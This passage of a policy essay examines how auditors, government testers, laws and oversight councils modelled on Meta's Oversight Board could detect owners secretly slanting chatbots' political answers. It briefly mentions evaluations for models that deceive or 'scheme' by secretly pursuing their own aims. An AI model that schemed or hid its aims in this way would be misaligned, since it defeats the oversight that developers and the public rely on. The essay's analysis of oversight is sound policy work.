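| Commercial testers, such as Forum AI | Customers and investors | Public products, or more if a customer arranges it | Depends on the contract | A main subject for Forum AI |

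### Checks from inside the company

An internal audit department tests whether a company follows its own rules, and reports to the board rather than to the executives it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could set one up. Internal auditors work for the developer, so they can't replace outside auditors, but they can read records and interview staff without negotiating for access.

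Some of what Gomez and colleagues want internal auditors to examine would help against steering, such as who has access to which systems, what the logs record and who can override a decision. An internal auditor who had checked these at xAI before May 2025 might have noticed that one employee could rewrite Grok's instructions without approval. But the paper focuses on other dangers, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own.

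Internal auditors are also only as independent as the board they report to. If an auditor at SpaceX found that Musk had ordered a political slant in the company's AI answers, the report would go to directors who cannot dismiss Musk.

### Evaluators whom developers invite

Developers also commission outside tests, and Gomez and colleagues list three organisations that run them. METR looks for dangerous capabilities, Irregular measures skill at cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looks for deception and "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Apollo's work comes closest to a search for hidden slant, but Apollo looks for aims the developer did not intend, whereas an owner who steers a model intends the slant.

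Irregular, a commercial company, sells its services to developers. METR has said that it takes no fee for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models and computing credits. Even without a fee, an evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to get access again. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, and said this was not true of its other published reports.

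IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reports that both companies are selecting their own outside evaluators. Some groups evaluate developers without being selected by them, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety. Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* (2025) reports that the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta all lacked a comprehensive strategy for controlling highly capable systems. The institute's grades concern safety, so a developer could score well and still slant its answers on political topics such as taxes.

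### Government testers

The American government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. It tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. It has examined political content at least once, when it measured how often models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor to American developers, repeated Chinese government narratives. It has published nothing similar about American chatbots and American parties.

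CAISSI's independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the department. Informal reporting would badly damage a test of whether a model is unfair to the president, though it may do little harm to a test of whether a model can write a computer virus, because the White House presumably wants an accurate answer to that.

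Britain's AI Security Institute is also part of a government department. It has studied political influence by taking part in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which measured how well AI models persuade people when told to. The experiments did not test whether ChatGPT or Grok favours a British party.

### The people who study slant

Academics have done most of the research on political slant in AI answers, including the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Developers do not choose them, and they can publish what they like, but without developers' internal records they rarely find out who caused a slant.

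Journalists have similar limits, unless someone leaks them a document. Their owners may also have ties to the companies they test. The *Washington Post* tested Claude and other chatbots, and the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, a large investor in Claude's developer. Nothing suggests that this affected the results. The newspaper also published enough of its method for others to repeat the test, which makes the results easier to trust than those of a secret audit.

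Forum AI is unusual because it sells evaluations and calls political bias a major focus. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* proposes asking each model thousands of questions on contested topics, grading the answers by rules that experts help write, and checking whether the answers systematically favour one view. It points out that the American government's rules against "woke" AI do little if agencies simply accept developers' own test results.

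Forum AI wants private bodies to certify models, and says the assessors should have "no financial stake in the outcome". A company that sells certificates would have trouble meeting that condition. If developers are its customers, a reputation for refusing to certify their models would hurt its sales.

### Why AVERI does not audit

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits and works on standards for them. He complained that developers "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

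AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself. Brundage describes it as a think tank and expects accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups to do the work. Whether or not this was his main reason, the separation avoids a conflict of interest, because an organisation that both wrote the standards and sold the audits could profit by making the standards fit its own services or easy for its clients to pass.

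AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to run for two years with 14 staff. Its funders include charitable foundations, individual investors and some current and former employees of AI developers, but not their executives. Another funder is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes AI standards and would benefit if audits became common. Its funding creates a much weaker conflict of interest than money from OpenAI would, but it gives AVERI a reason to prioritise the risks that insurers care about.

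Brundage thinks big customers, insurers, investors or regulators could push developers into accepting audits. But Kahn notes that few people have the right skills, and the companies they would audit offer many of them lucrative jobs. An auditor who hopes to work at Google may hesitate to criticize it.

### What the law requires

No American state or federal law requires an outside audit of political slant. The main laws and proposals on checking developers concern other risks.

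| Law or plan | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check | What they would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mostly the developer itself | Catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | Mostly the developer itself | Catastrophic risk |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | The developer and outside evaluators | Systemic risks, including harmful manipulation |
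| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Up to five approved private bodies | Goals set by the state |
| FRONTIER Act | In Congress, not passed | Licensed private bodies | How the largest developers manage risk |
| California's SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | Accredited private bodies | Standards for avoiding harm |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | An auditor each company hires | Model safety and unauthorised access to computers |

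California's law applies to developers of the most powerful models and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A slanted answer about a governor's record would fall far short of that threshold. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a member of the non-profit Fathom, says that the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois still leave developers "grading their own homework".

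The European code goes further on access, saying that developers of the riskiest models should give outside evaluators free access to test them. Developers should also make the board or a similar body responsible for checking that risk controls work. The code does not call for evaluators to measure partisan lean. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

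Fathom instead promotes independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state licenses to check developers. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government chooses the goals, competing organisations work out how to test for them, and developers volunteer for the tests. Fathom compares the process to a crash test. The organisation would examine the product itself rather than only check whether the developer had kept its word.

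Developers would volunteer for certification mainly to gain protection in court. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* summarises a talk in which Fathom's representative said that a certified company would be presumed to have taken extra care, though someone suing it could try to disprove this. The representative's examples of goals were child safety, privacy, and whether people can control and understand a model, and did not include political slant. Slant also fits the scheme badly because hardly anyone sues over a slanted answer, so a certificate of neutrality would give developers little legal protection.

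Connecticut is trying this model first. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations. Certificates from these organisations would help companies in court but not fully protect them. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. California's SB 813 would have given certified developers stronger protection from lawsuits, but it failed in this year's session.

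The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the bill. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends it by comparing AI developers to Boeing, which does not decide alone whether its planes are safe.

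The bill's chances look poor for now. At the end of September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The White House accord will probably produce results sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed it on September 29. Each company committed to set up internal controls, get an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

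On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but they set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". So by January, Grok's developer may have an outside auditor for the first time under this accord, but the auditor would have no instruction to check Grok for political bias.

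The government could later add checking for political slant to the auditors' task. One vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord is Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission proposed treating undisclosed steering as deception. Checking for slant would give auditors a reason to read system prompts, but it would also let an administration with strong views about "woke" AI influence what they looked for.

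### The developers' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to write common rules for the industry. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that the brokerage industry pays for FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

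OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, news reports gave its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 and do not appear to have done so yet.

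No government agency would supervise the new body, so the plan lacks the most important part of the FINRA model. The companies had wanted federal oversight. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's original report, reports that a draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

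Without a supervisor, the same companies would pay for the body, help to write its standards and decide which auditors qualify. An auditor that was too critical could lose its certificate as well as its client. The list of possible leaders shows how closely connected the field is. 李 reports that the candidates for scientific adviser included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who is on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

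Nobody expects Meta or most developers of open-weight models to join the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry worry that the three founders could use the standards to keep out smaller competitors. None of the reported tasks involves political slant, and the founders would have little reason to add it. A common standard for neutrality might embarrass OpenAI, which helps pay for the body, because its models leaned furthest left in several tests.

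### What happens when companies pay their auditors

Under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay their own auditors. AI Frontiers calls this the main design flaw of independent verification, because an auditor with high standards may lose customers to one with lower standards. Other industries have long had this problem.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen could have lost this income by objecting to the accounts, though that does not prove why its auditors went along with them.

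Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for the ratings, and could switch to another agency if they expected a better rating there. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this, so the fees can't explain all of it.

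The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from an experiment that separated its effect from other causes. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers had other people measure the same chimneys and found that 59% did.

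For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made the changes together, nobody can tell how much the random assignment achieved by itself.

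A simple inequality, offered only as an illustration, shows why slant would make the conflict worse. Suppose an auditor has found something that the developer wants to hide. Let

- *F* be the future fees the auditor expects from the developer,
- *r* be how much a critical report raises the chance of losing them,
- *q* be the chance that someone later exposes a false clean report, and
- *L* be what that exposure would cost the auditor.

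An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly if

*q* × *L* > *r* × *F*

Suppose the developer pays $3 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for five years, so *F* is $15 million. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, publishing one costs the auditor an expected $7.5 million. The auditor would be honest if exposure cost it more than $15 million when the chance of exposure is 50%, or more than $150 million when the chance is 5%.

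Enron's bankruptcy exposed its accounts, and defaults exposed the mortgage ratings, but no comparable event exposes a political slant. If an auditor certifies a slanted chatbot as fair, nobody can tell after an election which voters the chatbot moved. The auditor can also defend the certification by saying that people disagree about what "neutral" means. For slant, *q* is therefore probably low, and a remedy has to work mainly by reducing *r*.

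### Which remedy would work for slant?

Random assignment reduces *r* most directly. If a third party draws each year's auditor from a list, a developer cannot reward a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. In audits for political slant, the third party could draw two auditors with different politics and publish any disagreements. This would ease some of the suspicion that the auditor is as biased as the model.

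The method needs a long enough list of auditors, but few people can audit an advanced AI developer. The Gujarat researchers could also check their auditors' work by measuring the smoke again. Someone could check part of an audit for political slant the same way, by repeating the questions or comparing the logged system prompt with the published one. But judging again whether an essay on immigration was fair would only produce a second opinion.

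Under a levy, each developer would contribute to a fund according to its revenue or number of users, and the fund would hire and pay the auditors. Since the Enron scandal, the United States has used a levy to fund the board that inspects accounting firms, although companies still choose and pay their own accountants. Money is not the main obstacle. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, auditing all six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $30 million, about 7% of what Musk gave to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms.

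Deciding who would run the fund is harder. If the developers ran it, they would again be choosing their own auditors, but as a group. A government-run fund would let officials stop paying an auditor whose findings they disliked.

A public auditor would have the strongest access, since a law could force developers to open their records. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum safety standards and direct examinations of the largest developers. Under the plan, private experts could help, but the government is "never replaced as the central regulatory authority".

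This makes sense for weapons and cyberattacks, where a government mostly wants the same thing as its citizens. It is the worst of the four remedies for slant, because the chatbot would be describing the same people who oversee the auditor. Congress could reduce the danger by giving the job to an office like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a single 15-year term and does not report to the president. But a law that let any public office judge the fairness of political answers would face the same free-speech objections as the Federal Trade Commission's proposal.

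An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers instead. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to examine the developer closely and charge more for careless work. The essay compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street saves money whenever a fire does not spread.

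Even for catastrophic risks, insurance may take a long time to work. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim, so insurers cannot set sensible prices. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, without insurers ever developing a good way to check their customers' security.

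The more basic problem is that political slant causes almost no insurable losses. If a $2 million audit cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 1% to 0.5%, it would save the insurer an expected $5 million a year, so the insurer would pay for it. But a voter who received a slanted answer about tariffs has lost no money and has no one to sue. The harm, if there is any, is a small change in an election result that affects everyone. Expected claims are close to zero with or without an audit, so the insurer would not pay for one.

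There are exceptions. A politician can sue if a model falsely accuses them of a crime, as a Google model did to Senator Blackburn, and customers might sue a developer that broke an advertised promise of neutrality. Insurers might therefore pay for checks on false statements about real people. They would still ignore filtering, because leaving out a true fact about a candidate rarely gives anyone a legal claim.

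| Remedy | Who would choose the auditor | Main weakness for slant |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chance, from an approved list | Too few auditors, and someone has to approve the list |
| Levy | Whoever runs the fund | Developers or officials could capture the fund |
| Public auditor | The government | The government has a stake in the answers |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Slant produces almost no claims |

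Random assignment and a levy would work best together, as they did in Gujarat. The fund would need managers whom neither the developers nor the White House could dismiss. Universities, news organisations and both parties could, for instance, nominate them for long, fixed terms. Foundations could start such a fund without a new law. Fathom refuses corporate money, including from AI developers, according to its page about Axios' *Bill spotlight*, so raising money this way is at least possible.

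A fund without legal powers could pay for good tests of public answers, but it couldn't make a developer show auditors its system prompts or messages from its owner. Large customers, such as a state government or a big company buying chatbots for its staff, could help by refusing to sign a contract until the developer gave the fund's auditors access. Developers with nothing to hide might agree early to win the business, and those that refused would at least attract attention.

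## What could an oversight council add?

Auditors measure a developer against a standard, but somebody has to choose that standard. An answer about a wealth tax can give both sides equal space and still misstate the evidence, and an audit firm has no special authority to decide whether equal space or accuracy matters more. An oversight council is a standing group of outsiders that reviews a developer's decisions and gives advice or binding rulings. It could choose the standard and publish its reasons. It could also hear complaints from users, which auditors rarely do.

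Suzanne Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, argues in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic's published principles for Claude direct the model's behaviour but give users no appeal or remedy when they think an answer was wrong. If Claude avoids a political question, Nossel wants it to explain why and say whether it could have restricted the user less. That explanation would be weak evidence, because the reasons models give for their behaviour are often made up. A council could instead ask Anthropic for the rule behind the refusal and publish a decision that also applied to later users.

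### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Mark Zuckerberg announced the Oversight Board in 2018, when Facebook's reputation was very poor. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused data on millions of Facebook users, and critics blamed Facebook for helping to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. The Board has about 20 members from around the world and issued its first decisions in January 2021.

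Users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board accepts a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and Board member, compares the Board's work to a court's in the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). Members first ask whether Meta followed its own rules, then whether those rules comply with international human rights law.

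Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up. It must also reply publicly to the Board's policy advice, but may reject it. A law journal article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, points out that even the rulings "technically bind no one", because the Board has no legal authority and exists at Meta's whim.

Yoshino says Meta has nevertheless obeyed every ruling, and the Board has now issued more than 200. The hardest test involved a January 2023 speech, streamed on Facebook, in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence. Meta left the video up, and on June 29 the Board ordered its removal. Yoshino recalls that Board members feared Hun Sen would ban Facebook or shut down the country's internet, but Meta complied. The Board also advised Meta to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but Meta rejected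 that advice in August, after Cambodia's July election.

Meta had answered 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. One of them, which followed a case about an altered video of Joe Biden, led Meta to label manipulated media. Yoshino thinks the recommendations have had more effect than the rulings, because many rulings concerned plain mistakes that Meta would have corrected if anyone there had looked properly.

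### Who chooses and pays the members

Meta chose many of the Board's first members, but the Board now recruits its own, according to *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member's essay in Just Security. Meta says that it cannot fire members and that its employees and their spouses cannot join.

Meta is the only contributor to the irrevocable trust that funds the Board. Meta cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to give more. It contributed more than $200 million between 2020 and early 2025, or about $40 million a year, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. In 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut its contribution, planned further cuts and might stop paying after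 2028. Meta had also been sending the Board fewer cases. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, co-chair Carozza announced money to keep the Board running through 2028 but mentioned none for later years.

### When Meta changed the rules

In January 2025, Meta changed its content moderation policies without first consulting its Oversight Board. Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and dropped hate-speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. Meta also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts, relying on user reports instead, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

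The Board could not suspend the new rules, because its binding power covers only individual posts. In April, about 15 weeks later, it complained that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". It also made 17 recommendations, and Meta promised to answer within 60 days, according to The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*.

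This is the closest precedent for an owner who orders a change to a chatbot's instructions. Zuckerberg could rewrite the rules that the Board was interpreting, so he never had to defy a ruling. A council that could only correct individual answers would have the same weakness. That weakness would matter more for a chatbot, because correcting one answer about immigration does nothing for the thousands of people who ask the same question later.

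A coalition of more than 250 advocates and organisations asked the whole Board to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. In Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025), a spokesman for a rival group, the Real Facebook Oversight Board, said that Meta had ignored the Board's members and that "the experiment has failed".

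Conservatives have the opposite complaint. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the abandoned rules "censorship initiatives" in a headline. The article also criticised the Board for asking Meta to study the effects of Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts. Many Republicans had already turned against the Board in 2021, when it upheld Meta's decision to suspend Donald Trump.

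The April 2025 rulings only partly support the charge of censorship. The Board allowed posts that discussed transgender people's access to bathrooms but ordered the removal of posts with racist slurs. Nossel, replying to critics who call the Board toothless, concedes that its powers are "sharply limited" but says this is a reason for stronger oversight. Yoshino asks what the alternative would have been, and says he has seen no evidence that the Board helped Meta avoid regulation. Whether it did is hard to know, because nobody can observe the laws that governments might have passed without the Board.

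### What Board members propose for AI

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (July 2026) list what an AI council would need. They say its funding should be irrevocable, and its members should serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for misconduct or a similar cause. The council should publish its reasons, and the company should have to respond publicly to both rulings and advice. They also want a standard that the company cannot change when it becomes inconvenient, such as a published constitution or human rights law.

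Human rights law would help with some kinds of slant. The UN committee that interprets the main treaty on political rights says voters should form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind", which could cover a secret instruction to favour a candidate. The right to receive information could cover refusals like those in the Oversight Board's study of ten models. But human rights law does not specify how much space an answer about taxes should give each party, so a council would need its own rules for that.

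The founding member's essay in Just Security proposes several layers of oversight, including boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils". For political slant, users could report strange answers, academics could test whether those answers form a pattern, and a board could demand the developer's records. The essay leaves open how the user councils would choose their members, which matters because committed partisans would be the most likely to volunteer.

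Two later pieces continued the campaign. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on experience at Meta to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. On October 1, the Oversight Board (2026) called for carefully designed oversight in *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*, an open letter to the people building AI.

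These writers have a stake in the idea. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reports that the Board is losing funding from Meta and wants to work for other companies, but that Meta has so far refused to let it. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* points out that a second client would improve the Board's credibility and might bring new funding. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, presents even the study of ten models as part of an effort to extend the Board's influence. Some people outside the Board also favour independent oversight. For example, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

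The members' admissions are more persuasive than their praise because they count against the Board. Yoshino says a board starting today should not depend on one company for funding. He also says other technology companies turned the Board down because they saw it as too closely tied to Meta, worried about confidentiality, and did not want Meta to get the credit. Some also told him they could read its published opinions for free.

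Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside Facebook, heard another reason from companies that had considered boards of their own: their reputations were not bad enough to need one. Yoshino expects AI developers to wait for a crisis too. Secret political steering is unlikely to cause one, because it may never be discovered.

### Councils that only advise

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and closed it about a week later. Thousands of employees had objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. The Responsible AI Institute also mentions criticism that the council lacked transparency. A council on political slant could hardly leave out prominent conservatives, so it would have to survive the kind of protest that ended Google's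 council.

Advisers can also resign, which may attract more attention than their advice did. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) describes the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project amid the outcry, but the resignations effectively ended the board, so its members could apply this kind of pressure only once.

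In October 2025, OpenAI set up a well-being council of eight experts to advise it on healthy use of chatbots. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions. A similar council on politics could help write grading rules for political answers, but it would have no way of knowing whether staff followed them.

Companies can also ask for advice they have already decided to take. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that its non-profit would stay in control. In July, an OpenAI commission concluded that AI was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern and that a non-profit should keep control, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*.

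### Asking the public

A developer could let the public choose the standard. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained a small model on the principles that won broad support and compared it with one trained on principles its staff had written.

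About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other model in a test of social stereotypes, but the two had similar political leanings.

One reason may be how the experiment handled disagreement. Some participants wanted a chatbot to put the common good above individual preferences, and others wanted it to put individual liberty first. Neither principle won enough support across groups, so Anthropic left both out. Selecting principles this way produces ones that most people accept, but a model still has to answer questions people disagree about.

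A citizens' assembly can work through a dispute instead of setting it aside. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends over about five months hearing evidence on abortion. They recommended a more liberal law, and two thirds of voters later supported repealing the constitutional ban. An assembly could similarly decide which political questions a chatbot should treat as factual. It would have a stronger claim to represent the public than a board of experts, but it could not monitor a developer from day to day, and whoever chose its witnesses and questions would still have influence.

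### Designing a council for political slant

A council that reviews political slant in AI answers needs members whom neither the owner nor the government chose. Letting members choose their successors, as the Board now does, keeps the company out of the selection but may produce a council whose members think alike. Universities, news organisations and both political parties could instead each nominate some of the members, as they might for an audit fund.

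Partisan balance would make the council more credible but could paralyse it. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign-finance law, has six members, with at most three from any one party. It needs four votes to act, so it often deadlocks. A council could reduce this problem by requiring different majorities for different decisions. Any three members might be able to publish an instruction or a test result, while an order to change the model would need votes from both sides. Dissenting members could publish their own conclusions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for similar openness about disagreements between evaluators.

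The safest funding is an endowment, paid before the council makes its first decision. If the council spent 4% of it each year, the endowment would have to be 25 times the annual budget. A council as expensive as Meta's would need an endowment of about $1 billion, but one that dealt only with political answers might manage on $10 million a year, which would require $250 million. A shared fund that several developers had to pay into would cost less at the start, though each developer could threaten to leave.

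The council would also need to see the developer's change log. Without it, members would depend on leaks and on users noticing something odd. They should be able to publish any political instruction they find without the developer's permission, after removing genuine security secrets. Fixed terms would protect individual members from dismissal. The council's contract should also require long notice, for example two years, so that an owner could not close the whole council just before an election.

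A contract could also make the council's orders enforceable. Schuett and colleagues describe external boards as separate legal entities that have a contract with the company, which would let the council sue if the developer broke its promises. A private agreement also raises fewer free-speech problems than a government order. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect newspapers from a lawsuit for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret. A court might still hesitate to enforce an order to restore an earlier prompt, because that goes further than making the developer pay damages.

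### A secret change one month before an election

Suppose that 30 days before a national election, an owner orders staff to add an instruction to a chatbot's system prompt. The model must now emphasise rising prices whenever someone asks about the governing party's candidate. This is filtering, because every fact in the answers is true. The developer does not announce the change.

| Form of council | How it would find out | What it could do | How fast |
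|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | From a leak or the news | Object or resign in public | Within a day of finding out, which may be never |
| Board like Meta's | From an appeal or a leak | Order a correction to one answer and advise removing the sentence | About two weeks to several months after an appeal |
| Citizens' assembly | It would not be watching | Set a rule in advance | Months before the election |
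| Council with a change log and power to publish | From the log, the same day | Publish the sentence and its effect, and order its removal | About five days |

The record of Meta's Oversight Board indicates how long a similar board might take to rule. Meta suspended Trump on January 7, 2021, and the Board ruled on May 5, 118 days later. It then gave the company six months to decide how long the suspension should last, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The Board has since created a faster procedure. Its first decisions under that procedure, on two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas, took 12 days in December 2023.

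In July 2020, campaigners urged the American members of Facebook's Oversight Board to resign unless they got the power to act quickly against voter suppression, according to Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020). The Board issued its first decisions almost three months after that year's presidential election.

The five days in the last row are an estimate. Members could read the new sentence on the first day and question the developer on the second. Testers could then run the same questions with the old and new prompts, as the *New York Times* did with Grok, and collect several thousand answers through the API in a day or two. That would leave a day for the developer to reply. If people's election questions were spread evenly over the month, about 83% would come after publication on the fifth day, 60% after a ruling that took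 12 days, and none after one that took 118 days.

Publishing the sentence would not remove it. The owner might defend it as fair, since prices had risen, and council members from the two parties might disagree about whether it was. The council could still publish the wording and the date, and let voters judge. It would have a stronger case if the developer had already promised not to make such changes in secret.

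An owner could also wait until the last weekend before an election to change the instructions, when even five days would be too slow. The contract could therefore bar changes to instructions about parties, candidates and ballot measures in the final 60 days unless the council had seen the change first. Emergencies would need an exception. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI had to act the same evening, and waiting for a committee would have made things worse. In such cases, the developer could make the fix immediately and publish the text of the new instructions within a day.

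Staff might also leave the change out of the log, or the owner might have ordered a slanted fine-tune months earlier. The council would then depend on an employee to report it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, but employees would have to believe that it could protect them. In the autumn of 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to its internal oversight bodies. Their *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts. This is only their side of the dispute. But if employees at any developer have that fear, a council should have a contract that forbids retaliation against anyone who shows it a hidden instruction, and enough money to pay that person's lawyer.
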